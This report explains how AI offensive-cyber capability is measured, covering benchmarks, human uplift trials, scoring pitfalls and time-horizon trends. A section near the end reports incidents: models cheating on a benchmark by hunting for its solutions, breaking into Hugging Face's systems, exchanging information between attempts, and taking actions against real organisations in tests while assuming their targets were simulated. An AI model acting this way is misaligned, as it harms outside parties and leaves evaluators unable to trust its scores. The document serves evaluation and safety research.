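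As with Zero Energy, it is unclear what counts as hardened, because Irregular doesn't say which of its targets it considers fully hardened and OpenAI doesn't name the products it tested. OpenAI doesn't report how many targets it tried or how many runs failed. OpenAI's result shows that Astra can break into at least some well-defended products, while FrontierCyber gives a better idea of how often Astra succeeds across many products under fixed limits. Neither result is necessarily the most that current models can do, because in November 2026 OpenAI released *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a model trained specifically to find and validate exploitable vulnerabilities.

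### Uneven results on single skills

Irregular also gives models 22 short tasks that each test one skill, which it calls Atomic Challenges. They cover attacks on simulated networks, vulnerability research and exploitation, and evasion. These are the average success rates from Irregular's report on Sol and its later report on Astra:

| Skill | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol, first report | GPT-5.6 Sol, later report | GPT-6 Astra |
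|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Network attacks | 100% | 98% | 94% | 100% |
| Vulnerability research and exploitation | 92% | 91% | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 54% | 56% | 51% | 52% |

Astra never failed a task in the first two categories, so they can no longer measure improvement. Its 100% score in vulnerability research and exploitation is also a poor guide to its performance against real products, since it solved only 38% of the tasks in FrontierCyber.

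GPT-5.5 had already reached this level on evasion, and the three models' scores differ by no more than the five points between Sol's two scores. Astra solved 20 of the 22 tasks at least once, and both unsolved tasks must be in evasion because it scored perfectly everywhere else. GPT-5.5 and Sol had each solved all 22 in the earlier test, though Irregular may have changed the tasks since then.

FrontierCyber doesn't yet measure how much a model's poor ability to avoid detection would matter against real products. Irregular says it could add challenges in which the model must reach its objective without setting off specified alerts.

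## Trials of how much a model helps a person

The tests described so far measure what a model can do by itself. Many attackers will do part of the work themselves, and the danger then depends on how much better they perform with a model than without one. Researchers call this improvement uplift and measure it in trials with people.

### Why an autonomous score does not give the uplift

For a given kind of person, task and time limit,

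uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success without it).

An autonomous score doesn't measure how much a model helps a person, because it leaves out what the person could have done without the model. If an expert would succeed 95% of the time unaided, even a perfect model can add only five percentage points. A much weaker model could add more for a novice who would otherwise get stuck at the start.

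The score also doesn't show how well a person and a model work together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that tests can understate the risk when a model fails at a step a person could easily handle. But people can also get less out of a model than it could achieve alone. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with language models were about four times as accurate as those without, but the models alone often did better than the novices using them.

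### How a trial measures uplift

In a randomised controlled trial, researchers randomly assign people to a group with the model or a control group without it, and give both groups the same tasks and time. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in skill and motivation, so a difference in their results too large to be chance is probably due to the model. In interviews for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked 16 people who had run such trials what can go wrong.

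The result depends first on which tools the control group may use, often including a search engine. Control participants with internet access can secretly use a chatbot, which makes the measured uplift too small. Researchers can block chatbot sites, hand out restricted laptops, or let participants admit to cheating afterwards without a penalty.

Real attackers don't volunteer for trials, so researchers recruit students or professionals instead. These people differ from attackers in motivation and in how well they use AI. One interviewee expected a model to give little help to someone who had never used a chatbot, but possibly much more to the same person six months later.

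Most trials measure whether people finish the task, how many steps they complete and how long they take. The tasks can cover only a few of the ways to attack a system, and a model that doesn't help people with one may still help them with another.

Participants know whether they have the model, and their expectations may change how hard they try. The model can also change. An interviewee preparing a cyber trial noticed that the same model had begun to refuse more requests.

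Finally, a trial needs enough people to distinguish uplift from luck, a property known as statistical power. Suppose that about 30% of people complete the task and that each group has n members. For an 80% chance of detecting the uplift at the usual 5% significance level, the true uplift must be at least about

2.8 × √(2 × 0.3 × 0.7 / n).

The trials that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants. By the formula, the smallest uplift that a trial with 55 people in each group can reliably detect is 24 percentage points. Such a trial would usually miss an uplift of 10 points, which would take about 330 people per group to detect reliably.

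### Meta's trial of Llama 3

In 2024, Wan and colleagues recruited 62 Meta employees for CyberSecEval 3. Half were experts in offensive security, and the other half, whom the researchers called novices, had technical backgrounds but no such expertise. Each person spent an hour attacking a practice machine with only a search engine, then an hour attacking a different one with a search engine and Llama 3 405B. The model had no safety filter, and participants had to copy text between its chat window and their own terminal.

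Each attack had four phases: finding the services on the machine, identifying a way in, running commands as an ordinary user, and gaining full control. The novices completed 32 phases without the model and 39 with it, an increase of 22%. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.34). If the model had no effect, a gap at least this large would appear about a third of the time. No novice completed all four phases in either hour. The experts completed 6% fewer phases with the model, which was also not a statistically significant difference (p = 0.75).

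Even these small differences are hard to interpret, because everyone worked without the model first. Practice from the first hour could have improved results in the second, and time pressure could have worsened them. The team randomised which machine came first, so a difference in difficulty between the machines should not have favoured either condition. Randomising the order of the conditions as well would have balanced the effects of practice.

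Of the 31 novices, 22 felt they had learned faster or more efficiently with the model, but participants' ratings were very weakly related to how much their times had improved (correlations below 0.2).

### RAND's randomised trial

AISI commissioned RAND to run a larger trial focused on attackers below expert level. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) tested 157 people between September 2025 and January 2026. Some were novices and others were technical, including people with some cybersecurity background. Half of the participants had access to AI.

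The challenges made up three complete attack chains, covering network operations, attacks on an operating system, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Participants had eight hours. The AI group used leading chatbots from August 2025 or earlier, including GPT-5, o3, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The uplift in completing a whole chain was generally not statistically significant at either skill level. The estimates were nevertheless larger for novices:

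| Measure | Novices | Technical participants |
|---|---:|---:|
| Uplift in completing the easiest chain | 18 points | 5 points |
| Speed with AI, among people who completed a challenge | 2.2 times as fast | 1.4 times as fast |

Aguirre and colleagues treat these figures as limited evidence that AI narrows the gap between skill levels. The sample was too small to show much more. Even if novices made up half of it, with about 40 in each group, and about 30% of them finished the chain, a gap would have had to be about 20 percentage points to be significant. The trial could easily have missed a true uplift of 18 points, which would have been large enough to matter.

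The harder chains are more informative. Almost nobody completed them, with or without AI. Uplift in completion can't exceed the success rate of the group with the model, so these chatbots can't have helped participants much in finishing the harder chains within eight hours. They may still have helped participants get further through them.

The speed figures are less reliable than the completion figures because they include only people who finished. If AI enabled some weaker participants to finish, but slowly, their times would make the speed-up look smaller than it was.

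Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and think AI gave people basic skills, motivation to continue, or both. EURECOM's *Decompiling the Synergy* (2025) found something similar in reverse engineering. AI helped novices reach an expert's level of understanding and was most useful when people first looked at unfamiliar code. It was least useful for detecting vulnerabilities, because false alarms misled people.

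Refusals also limited the help people got. Half of the AI group had at least one request refused, and 40% of those people needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured the models together with their safeguards, and an attacker could get around those safeguards by using an open-weight model.

### The same challenges with agents

In June 2026, RAND published a follow-up that reran the challenges with AI agents available that April. Its researchers used Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, including the harder ones that almost nobody had completed in eight hours, at a total cost of less than $20. The researchers wrote simple prompts that contained no real security knowledge and intervened only when a process got stuck.

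This study compared agents with the people in the earlier trial. RAND did not recruit new participants or randomly assign anyone to use an agent, so the result doesn't measure uplift. It also doesn't show whether the improvement came from better models or from the change from chatbots to agents. A chatbot user has to understand the advice, run each command and report what happened, while an agent does this itself. Researchers could have separated the two effects by running the 2025 models as agents or giving people the 2026 models as chatbots.

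One run may also have had an unfair advantage, because it did not start from the same point as the human attempts. RAND saw the model use progress that a different model had already made on the target, which saved time and money. RAND presents this as a warning about systems that defenders have only partly repaired.

Still, the comparison does say something about uplift when combined with the earlier trial. Let a be the agent's success rate, c the novices' success rate without AI, and d the share of novices who would get the agent running and leave it to work. If the other novices do no better than before, then

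uplift = d × (a − c).

On the harder challenges, c was close to 0 and a was apparently close to 1, so the uplift would be roughly d. RAND's conclusion that novices can now carry out these attacks therefore depends on how many of them can install an agent and use it sensibly. RAND expects installation to become less of an obstacle, partly because chatbots can explain how to do it, but the follow-up did not test this with novices. Some low-skilled attackers do manage it. *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports a case with 14 victim companies, but a single case can't show how many others tried and failed.

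### A trial with an agent

A trial from November 2026 did give people an agent. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, formed 20 pairs of participants, matched mainly by experience of penetration testing, and randomly chose one person in each pair to use Claude Code with the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The other could not use any language model. Matching reduces the chance that one group is more skilled by luck, which is a serious risk with only 20 people in each.

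Each participant had eight hours to test an identical simulated network. Participants chose what to attack, because there was no flag to capture, and reported the weaknesses they had demonstrated. The researchers checked each report against a record of what the person had done. Experts then graded the findings from 1 point for minor information to 8 for complete control of a system.

People with the agent produced more valid findings and covered more of the network. More of them also found weaknesses on internal machines, which they couldn't reach directly from outside. But the highest score came from someone working without a language model.

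The researchers also ran the agent alone for the same length of time, and it failed to gain a foothold on any internal machine. An evaluator who saw only this result would have underestimated what a person could do with the agent. But the agent ran alone only once, compared with 20 attempts by people, so luck may explain part of the difference. Stronger models might also depend less on human guidance.

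Users of the agent attacked many more systems outside the agreed scope, which is a problem for legitimate testers. Criminals have no agreed scope, but targeting unnecessary systems could make their attacks easier to notice. The trial did not measure that risk.

Competitions provide larger samples but weaker evidence. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports on a Hack The Box contest with 120 AI-assisted teams and 958 human-only teams. Elite teams with AI completed up to 4.1 times as many tasks, while less-skilled teams did worse with it, the opposite of the pattern in RAND's trial. The teams chose for themselves whether to use AI, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Expertise may also matter more with agents than with chatbots, because someone has to notice when an agent is pursuing a bad idea. *The best human hacking team still out-solved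 the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports other Hack The Box results, in which AI-assisted teams were faster but the top human team solved more challenges.

### Results that arrive too late

RAND's trial appeared on 28 May 2026, about nine months after the newest models it tested. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber task models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would almost quadruple in nine months. RAND's follow-up, published four weeks after the trial, showed that the trial's results no longer described the available models. The follow-up is now out of date too. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that newer OpenAI models had beaten AISI's hardest range by December.

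Much of the delay in these trials is hard to avoid. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) estimates that ethical review, the experiments and the analysis can take weeks to months. When a new model comes out, researchers can't simply rerun the trial as they would a benchmark, because they need new participants. Those participants will have had more practice with AI than the previous group, so a difference between the two trials would not be due to the model alone.

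Meta's trial avoided most of the delay. Meta had access to Llama 3 405B before its release because it developed the model. It held all 12 sessions within two weeks and published the results when it released the model. The tradeoff was a small sample and only an hour per machine. A longer or larger trial before release would give stronger evidence but would delay the release.

Researchers can also learn more from trials they have already run. A biology trial from mid-2025, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), found no significant uplift among 153 novices. Of those with language models, 5.2% completed the workflow, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reexamined the participants' chats and found that the models had often given wrong advice where 2026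 models were more often right. The same method could show which of the chatbots' mistakes in RAND's trial newer models would avoid, but not what the participants would have done with better advice.

One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees proposed using staged releases, in which some users get a model before others. Researchers could then compare people with and without access while the model is still new. The developer would have to choose the early users at random, or by some rule unrelated to skill, for the comparison to be fair. Developers have instead given early access to their strongest cyber models to selected security organisations, whose staff are much more skilled than the novices in RAND's trial.

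## Why a score can understate or overstate a model's ability

A benchmark score depends on the test conditions as well as the model. A small budget or frequent refusals can make a model look weaker than it is, while published solutions and faulty tasks can make it look stronger. One test can have errors in both directions, so readers can't assume that every score is a minimum or that every score is inflated.

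### Small budgets

*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) measured how much the spending limit affects scores on a 39-challenge version of Cybench. Each model made three attempts per challenge and could spend up to $2.10 on each. The researchers then rescored the same attempts, counting a success only if the model had spent no more than $0.80. The agents didn't know their budgets, so they would presumably have worked the same way under a real limit of $0.80.

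| Model | Solved for $0.80 or less | Solved with the full budget |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% |

The larger budget added almost 19 percentage points for Opus 4.8 but less than three for GPT-5.5, which solved most challenges cheaply. A fourth model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, showed no gain because its run was limited to $0.75, which left no spending above $0.80 to examine.

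The type of limit also affects a model's score. V4 Flash used its tools an average of 145 times per attempt, compared with 21 for GPT-5.5, and was still solving new challenges after more than 800 uses. A limit on the number of steps would lower V4 Flash's score much more than a limit on spending, because each of its steps is cheap.

Extra spending raises scores more on some kinds of task than on others, so testers have to measure its effect separately for each benchmark. On a test of investigating past attacks, doubling V4 Flash's budget to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. But AISI found that scores on cyber ranges were still rising at 100 million tokens.

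### Few attempts and a fixed scaffold

Testers usually run a model in one fixed scaffold. An attacker can change the scaffold, the instructions or an open-weight model itself, and can keep trying until something works. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) measured how much an attacker could gain this way with eight hours on a high-end AI chip, at a computing cost of less than $36. They used Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, and gave it no help from people or stronger models.

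On 36 puzzles from InterCode-CTF, the original agent succeeded in 58% of single attempts (pass@1). The best method raised this by more than 40%, to at least 81%. Part of the gain came from letting the improved agent try several times. But the best method also did better than rerunning the original agent the same number of times, because it used what had gone wrong before. An ordinary pass@k score can therefore understate what a persistent attacker could achieve.

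Repeated attempts bring smaller and smaller gains. Wei and colleagues cite earlier work that found a pattern of roughly this form:

pass@k ≈ exp(−a × k^(−b)), with a and b both positive.

If pass@1 is 58%, then a is 0.545. With b = 0.5, chosen only for illustration, pass@4 would be 76% and pass@16 would be 87%. The first three extra attempts add 18 points and the next twelve add 11.

These gains depend on the attacker being able to retry, which is impossible if, for example, a login page locks the account after a few failures. Wei and colleagues recommend assessing targets that allow fresh attempts separately from those that don't. They also recommend that testers increase the number and length of attempts until scores level off, and show that this has happened.

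The 40% figure is weak evidence about current models. The model tested was small and is now old, and the strongest models already solve nearly all of InterCode-CTF, so they cannot improve by 40% on it.

The choice of scaffold can change a score a lot, even without an attacker's improvements. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) tested the same models in EnIGMA and D-CIPHER, two scaffolds designed for capture-the-flag puzzles. On new puzzles, GPT-4.1 solved 9.7% with EnIGMA and 5.1% with D-CIPHER, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 5.1% with both. A tester using only D-CIPHER would have concluded that the two models were equally good.

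### Refusals counted as failures

Claude Fable 5 scored 0% in the Cybench experiment by Kassianik and colleagues. It refused all 117 attempts before using any tools, so the score reflects its safeguards rather than its skill. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 9.4% because it refused 106 attempts, but it succeeded in all 11 others. Refusals also cost very little, which made Sol look like the cheapest model, at $0.42 per solved challenge compared with $1.16 for GPT-5.5.

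The researchers tested the GPT-5.6 models again after OpenAI had verified their account:

| Model | Refusals before verification | Score before | Score after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 106 of 117 | 9.4% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 39 of 117 | 65.8% | 85.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 10 of 117 | 79.5% | 72.6% |

Kassianik and colleagues don't attribute the changes to verification alone, because OpenAI may have changed other things between the two sets of runs. Luna's lower score supports their caution. But most of Sol's increase must come from fewer refusals, since all its failures in the first test were refusals.

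Leaving out the refused attempts would have overstated Terra's ability instead. Terra succeeded in 77 of the 78 attempts that it didn't refuse, or 99%, but in only 85.5% of all attempts after verification. It had probably refused many of the harder challenges, and it may have continued to refuse some. The only good solution is to test a version of the model that doesn't refuse. If that isn't possible, the report should give the number of refusals next to the score.

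Technical failures can also make a score understate a model's ability. Six of the 117 attempts by the Chinese model MiniMax M3 failed because of connection errors with the company hosting it. The researchers counted these as failures because they wanted to measure the whole system a customer would use. Repeating the attempts would give a better estimate of the model's skill.

### Testing an early version

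Outside testers sometimes receive a version of a model that the developer is still improving. According to Epoch AI, some of the first comparisons between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 used an early version of Mythos Preview that was about as good as GPT-5.5. The version that Anthropic gave its Project Glasswing partners on 7 April was much stronger. People who saw no great advance in Mythos Preview based on those tests therefore underestimated the version in use.

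AISI published its results for the stronger version in mid-May, about a month after the launch (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Until then, its public results understated what the partners' version could do.

### Memorised and published solutions

Contamination makes scores too high. CTF benchmarks are especially prone to it because players publish detailed solutions after each contest, and developers collect training data from the same websites.

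To avoid the problem, Lee, Bae and Yun entered agents in five 2025 contests while the contests were still running, before anyone had published the solutions. The agents shared one team account to keep from distorting the rankings. Software between the agents and the contest kept each agent's progress separate and passed on only the first correct flag for each puzzle.

With up to three attempts per puzzle, three models in two scaffolds solved an average of 6.3% of the live puzzles and 14.4% of those in NYU CTF Bench. The NYU CTF Bench puzzles predate all three models' training cutoffs, so contamination may explain the higher score, but the puzzles may also have been easier. Contest ratings suggest that the two sets were broadly similar in difficulty, but Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of difficulty and contamination. The three models ranked in the same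 order on both sets, which is weak evidence that contamination distorts scores more than rankings.

The team also told agents not to use anything they remembered about the puzzles in NYU CTF Bench, and the number solved fell from 49 to 35 out of 360. This drop isn't a reliable measure of how much the agents had relied on memory, because they can't forget on command, the instruction may have discouraged them from using general knowledge, and chance could explain part of the difference.

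Removing a model's tools gives clearer evidence. Kassianik and colleagues tried this on Boss of the SOC, a public contest from the company Splunk in which players investigate recorded attacks. They gave the models the questions but no access to the records. GPT-5.6 Sol still earned 50.5% of the points, while GPT-5.6 Terra earned 18.4%. With tools, they scored almost the same (91.4% and 92.1%).

The result shows that much of Sol's score could come from memory, but subtracting one score from the other would be wrong, because a model that remembers an answer may also be able to find it. The method should work even better for CTFs. A long random flag is almost impossible to guess, so a model that gives the correct flag without seeing the target has almost certainly memorised it.

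An agent with internet access can find a puzzle's answer online without having memorized it. When Lee and colleagues added web search to D-CIPHER, its score on NYU CTF Bench rose from 12.6% to 24.1%, or about 62 more solved puzzles across the three models. In the records, the team found 63 cases in which the agent had copied a flag and 8 in which it had used a published walkthrough, so cheating could explain the entire increase.

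New puzzles solve this problem only temporarily. A live contest ends before researchers can repeat their runs often enough to get precise results, and its solutions soon become public. The next contest has different puzzles, so differences in difficulty can hide or exaggerate a model's progress.

### How agents obtained their flags

In August 2026, *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* measured how often agents get a flag without carrying out an attack. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, attempted 240 challenges from Cybench, InterCode-CTF and two other collections.

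The researchers used software to divide each record into steps and find where the flag first appeared. A language model then judged whether the agent had carried out a real attack before that point. A second judge from a different company repeated the work as a check. People reviewed every case in which the flag first appeared in the agent's reasoning. The 1,056 flags that the agents found divide as follows:

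| How the agent obtained the flag | Flags | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| It carried out an attack | 770 | 72.9% |
| It worked out the flag by reasoning, with no attack visible in the record | 115 | 10.9% |
| The flag was exposed, so no attack was necessary | 151 | 14.3% |
| It remembered the flag or looked it up | 17 | 1.6% |
| Leak, guess or unclear | 3 | 0.3% |

The study calls the last three groups "unsupported". Together they make up 16.2% of the flags, ranging from 8.6% on CTFTiny to 31.0% on Cybench. On Robust CBC, the Cybench task that no model solved in 2024, all six models found the flag, but it was exposed, and none of them carried out the intended attack. A reader who saw only the scores would have mistaken this for a major advance.

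Counting only flags that followed an attack lowers each model's score by 17.4 to 22.6, which must be percentage points to fit the totals. Across all models, the success rate falls from 76% to 55%. This rule is too strict for some puzzles, particularly in cryptography, where reasoning can be a legitimate solution. Also counting flags that the agents worked out by reasoning gives a success rate of 64%.

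The correction also changed the order of the models, with a correlation of only 0.60 between the rankings before and after. The size of the correction depended much more on the benchmark than on the model, so a developer can make scores more accurate by repairing tasks, without having to correct each model's scores separately.

Finding shortcuts requires reading the whole record carefully. A simple search for suspicious commands flagged 29.0% of the unsupported cases and 28.2% of the real attacks, so it couldn't tell the two apart. It failed because the same command can be part of a proper analysis in one puzzle and reveal an exposed flag in another. The full method also makes mistakes. When security researchers rechecked a sample without seeing the verdicts, they agreed with the method on 93.5% of the solves it had judged real, but on only 86.7% of the cases in which it had found no attack.

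The 1.6% figure for memory and lookup probably understates contamination. If an agent remembers a published solution and carries it out against the target, the method counts this as a real attack. Contamination can therefore explain part of the gap between old and live puzzles, even though agents rarely recited a flag from memory.

Some unintended solutions show real skill, such as the ExploitGym exploits that used a different flaw from the one given. An agent that reads a flag left exposed by a badly built puzzle has not shown such skill.

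### The highest achievable score

Like FrontierCyber, other benchmarks may contain tasks that nobody can solve, because they are faulty or because the flaw can't be exploited. If u is the share of tasks that can be solved, a fairer score is

adjusted score = raw score / u.

Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of the 898 instances in ExploitGym, or 17.5%. The benchmark's creators told Epoch AI that 60% to 70% of the instances probably allow arbitrary code execution with mitigations off. Epoch uses the middle of this range, 65%, which gives

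0.65 × 898 = 583.7 solvable instances, and 157 / 583.7 = 27%.

The adjusted score would be 29% at one end of the range and 25% at the other, so the uncertainty about the maximum matters much less than the adjustment itself. The adjustment also changes how much room for improvement the benchmark seems to have.

The highest achievable score also depends on what counts as success. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the company's models had never found a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks, so they had found one for the other 700 (78%). That is more than Epoch's estimate allows. OpenAI's checker accepted any correct flag, while the original benchmark requires the agent to use the intended flaw. Some of the 700 answers probably came from exploiting other flaws or from cheating.

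Adjusting OpenAI's results is therefore risky. Epoch's method would raise GPT-6 Astra's score from 42.4% to 65%. But if OpenAI used the looser check for Astra too, the true maximum is higher than Epoch assumes, and the adjusted score should be below 65%.

Epoch makes a similar correction to CyberGym. It found that about 5% of the tasks describe the flaw too vaguely, so it sets the maximum score at 95%, which raises Mythos Preview's score from 83% to 87%. Epoch suspects that this correction is too small and that the benchmark is essentially saturated. The instructions don't make clear that the agent must use the described flaw, and leading models can cause some crash in at least 95% of tasks.

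A benchmark's creators can avoid most of this uncertainty by testing a working solution for every task, as Cybench does. Old tasks still need regular checks, since Lee and colleagues found faults such as missing files in 26 NYU CTF Bench challenges. For benchmarks without known solutions, the number of tasks that at least one model has properly solved gives a minimum for u. In ExploitGym's original experiments, that number was 239, or 27% of the instances, far below Epoch's estimate of how many can be solved.

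### When models act outside the test

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while trying to cheat on the ExploitGym benchmark by finding its solutions (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI said it had reduced the models' refusals for the test. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion.

Most of the agents in the incident had already obtained the correct flag by cheating before they broke into Hugging Face. They carried on because they had read that the benchmark also checks for the intended flaw. OpenAI's version did not make this check, so the break-in could not have improved their scores, and the flags they had obtained by cheating would have counted as successes if nobody had looked at the records.

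Agents in separate attempts also exchanged information, although OpenAI had meant them to work alone. The formulas for pass@k and standard errors treat attempts as independent. If one agent passes an answer to nine others, ten successes are evidence of only one solution.

Unsolvable tasks lower the maximum achievable score, but they also encourage cheating, which can raise the reported score. The 198 tasks that OpenAI's models had never solved make up 22% of ExploitGym, but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other came from this group. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) mentions a separate AISI test in which a model given an accidentally impossible task tried to get into the test infrastructure.

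The same article argues that the attack required only abilities that earlier benchmarks had shown. The incident partly supports those benchmarks, because the models succeeded against a real company's systems. But a single incident can't provide a success rate, and the models were detected.

AISI found a similar problem in its own tests later that month. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models on two cyber ranges. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, including some against a real open-source software project, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. AISI found no evidence that the actions caused harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%.

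AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access, so unlike OpenAI's models, they did not have to break out of an isolated environment. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task seem impossible to solve within the agent's limits. The mistake doesn't fully explain the behaviour, since agents acted the same way in some runs with correct instructions.

Some testers have connected models to the internet by accident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cyber tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Anthropic's first search of about 141,000 records missed one case. A larger search of about 481 million records found no further cases of similar or greater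 severity.

### Running tests safely

Testing a model without safeguards gives the best estimate of its maximum ability, but it is also among the most dangerous ways to run the model because it removes some of the protection against accidents. OpenAI found that running a model with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions could reduce the frequency of attacks on the infrastructure around ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100.

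Testing a model without internet access may understate what an attacker could do, but an agent with access can look up solutions or attack someone else's systems. AISI now requires a specific reason for giving agents internet access and is building finer controls over what they can reach.

AISI is also introducing monitoring that can block actions during a test, and extra checks that each task can be solved in the intended way. OpenAI had systems for monitoring its models' reasoning but did not use them on the tests that led to the Hugging Face incident. It estimates that its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI now requires such monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol is trained or evaluated with tools.

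Testers can't rely on a model to recognise when its actions have real consequences. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the AISI incident in a simulation. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Tests of models from other companies produced similar results.

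They recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. AISI (2026) concludes that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

### What a report needs to state

A reader can interpret a cyber score only if the report gives the following information:

- the exact version of the model, the date of the test, which safeguards were active and how many attempts ended in refusals
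- the scaffold and tools, whether the agent had internet access, and what it was told about the target
- the budget for each attempt, the number of attempts, how they were combined into a score, and whether the score was still rising at the limit
- when the tasks and their solutions became public, and what the testers did to check for contamination
- what counted as success, and whether anyone checked the records for shortcuts, cheating or contact between attempts
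- the number of tasks, how many are known to be solvable, and how the testers treated faulty tasks and technical failures.

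## Measuring progress over time and projecting it forward

A benchmark can show progress only until it saturates, and ExploitBench saturated in four months. To track progress for longer, researchers need a scale that still works after they replace the tasks. The most common such scale for cyber skills is the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert.

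### From attempts to a time horizon

METR, a research nonprofit, developed the method for software tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) applied it to 170 tasks that take people between one second and 30 hours.

The team first timed skilled people on the tasks. A task's length t is the geometric mean of the times taken by those who completed it. The team collected more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, and estimated the length of 21 tasks for which it had no timings. On tasks of a minute or more, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. Failed attempts don't count towards t, so hard tasks probably look shorter than they are.

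Each model then attempted each task about eight times. For each model, the team fitted a logistic curve that relates success to the logarithm of task length:

P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The fit gives two numbers. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and the probability is 50%, so h is the model's 50% horizon. The other number, β, shows how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The same curve gives the 80% horizon:

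h₈₀ = h / 4^(1/β).

A model can complete some tasks that are longer than its horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, and a factor of five corresponds to a β of about 0.86. OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes, so with that β it would complete 80% of 22-minute tasks and 22% of eight-hour tasks.

The last step is to fit a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date d, using the best models of each period:

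log h = a + b × d, which gives a doubling time of T = log 2 / b.

For models from 2019 to early 2025, the doubling time was 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. If the trend continues, a horizon of h₀ grows in m months to

h₀ × 2^(m/T).

Doubling times are more reliable than horizons. If every human completion time were too long by the same factor, all the horizons would be too, but the doubling time would stay the same. An unusually easy set of tasks also raises the horizons of all models together.

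### The first cyber horizons

In mid-2025, Sean Peters applied METR's method to five cyber benchmarks. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) reported that the best models of the time had a 50% horizon of six minutes and that horizons had doubled about every five months. Peters listed the study's weaknesses: each model had only one attempt per task, most of the human times were estimates made with AI help, and all the longer tasks were CTF puzzles.

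Another estimate from the same year, ten times as long, used data from Cyber Apocalypse, a March 2025 contest in which AI teams competed alongside thousands of human teams. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) reports that AI had a 50% horizon of about one hour of a median participant's effort. The caption of the paper's chart refers instead to the top 1% of human teams, so the comparison group is not entirely clear.

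Much of the gap between six minutes and one hour may come from whose solving times were used, and a horizon is hard to interpret without knowing this. For the Cybench puzzles, Peters mostly used first solve times, which come from the fastest team. Kwa and colleagues found a similar effect in software, where contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's own maintainers to fix the same problems.

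### Lyptus Research's larger study

Peters planned a larger study with Jack Payne that would add CVE-Bench and CyberGym, repeat each attempt and pay a professional to estimate task times. Lyptus Research, an AI safety organisation, published a similar study in 2026, using 291 tasks from the original five benchmarks and the two additions. Ten offensive security professionals helped calibrate the time estimates.

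According to the main results quoted by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 452*, horizons had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. The newest models, GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, had 50% horizons of 3.1 and 3.2 hours, above both trend lines.

The rise from six minutes to three hours in about eight months reflects a change in method as well as progress in the models. At Peters's doubling time of five months, a six-minute horizon would have grown to only 18 minutes in that period. Working backwards from 3.1 hours at Lyptus's doubling time of 5.7 months gives about 70 minutes for mid-2025. The true figure may be lower, since the newest models were above the trend, but most of the difference between the studies probably comes from better measurement.

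The new method also changed the long-run trend. Both studies started with GPT-2, from 2019, but Lyptus's doubling time since then is almost twice as long as Peters's. An error could have caused this difference if it were larger for short tasks than for long ones, but not if it affected all tasks equally.

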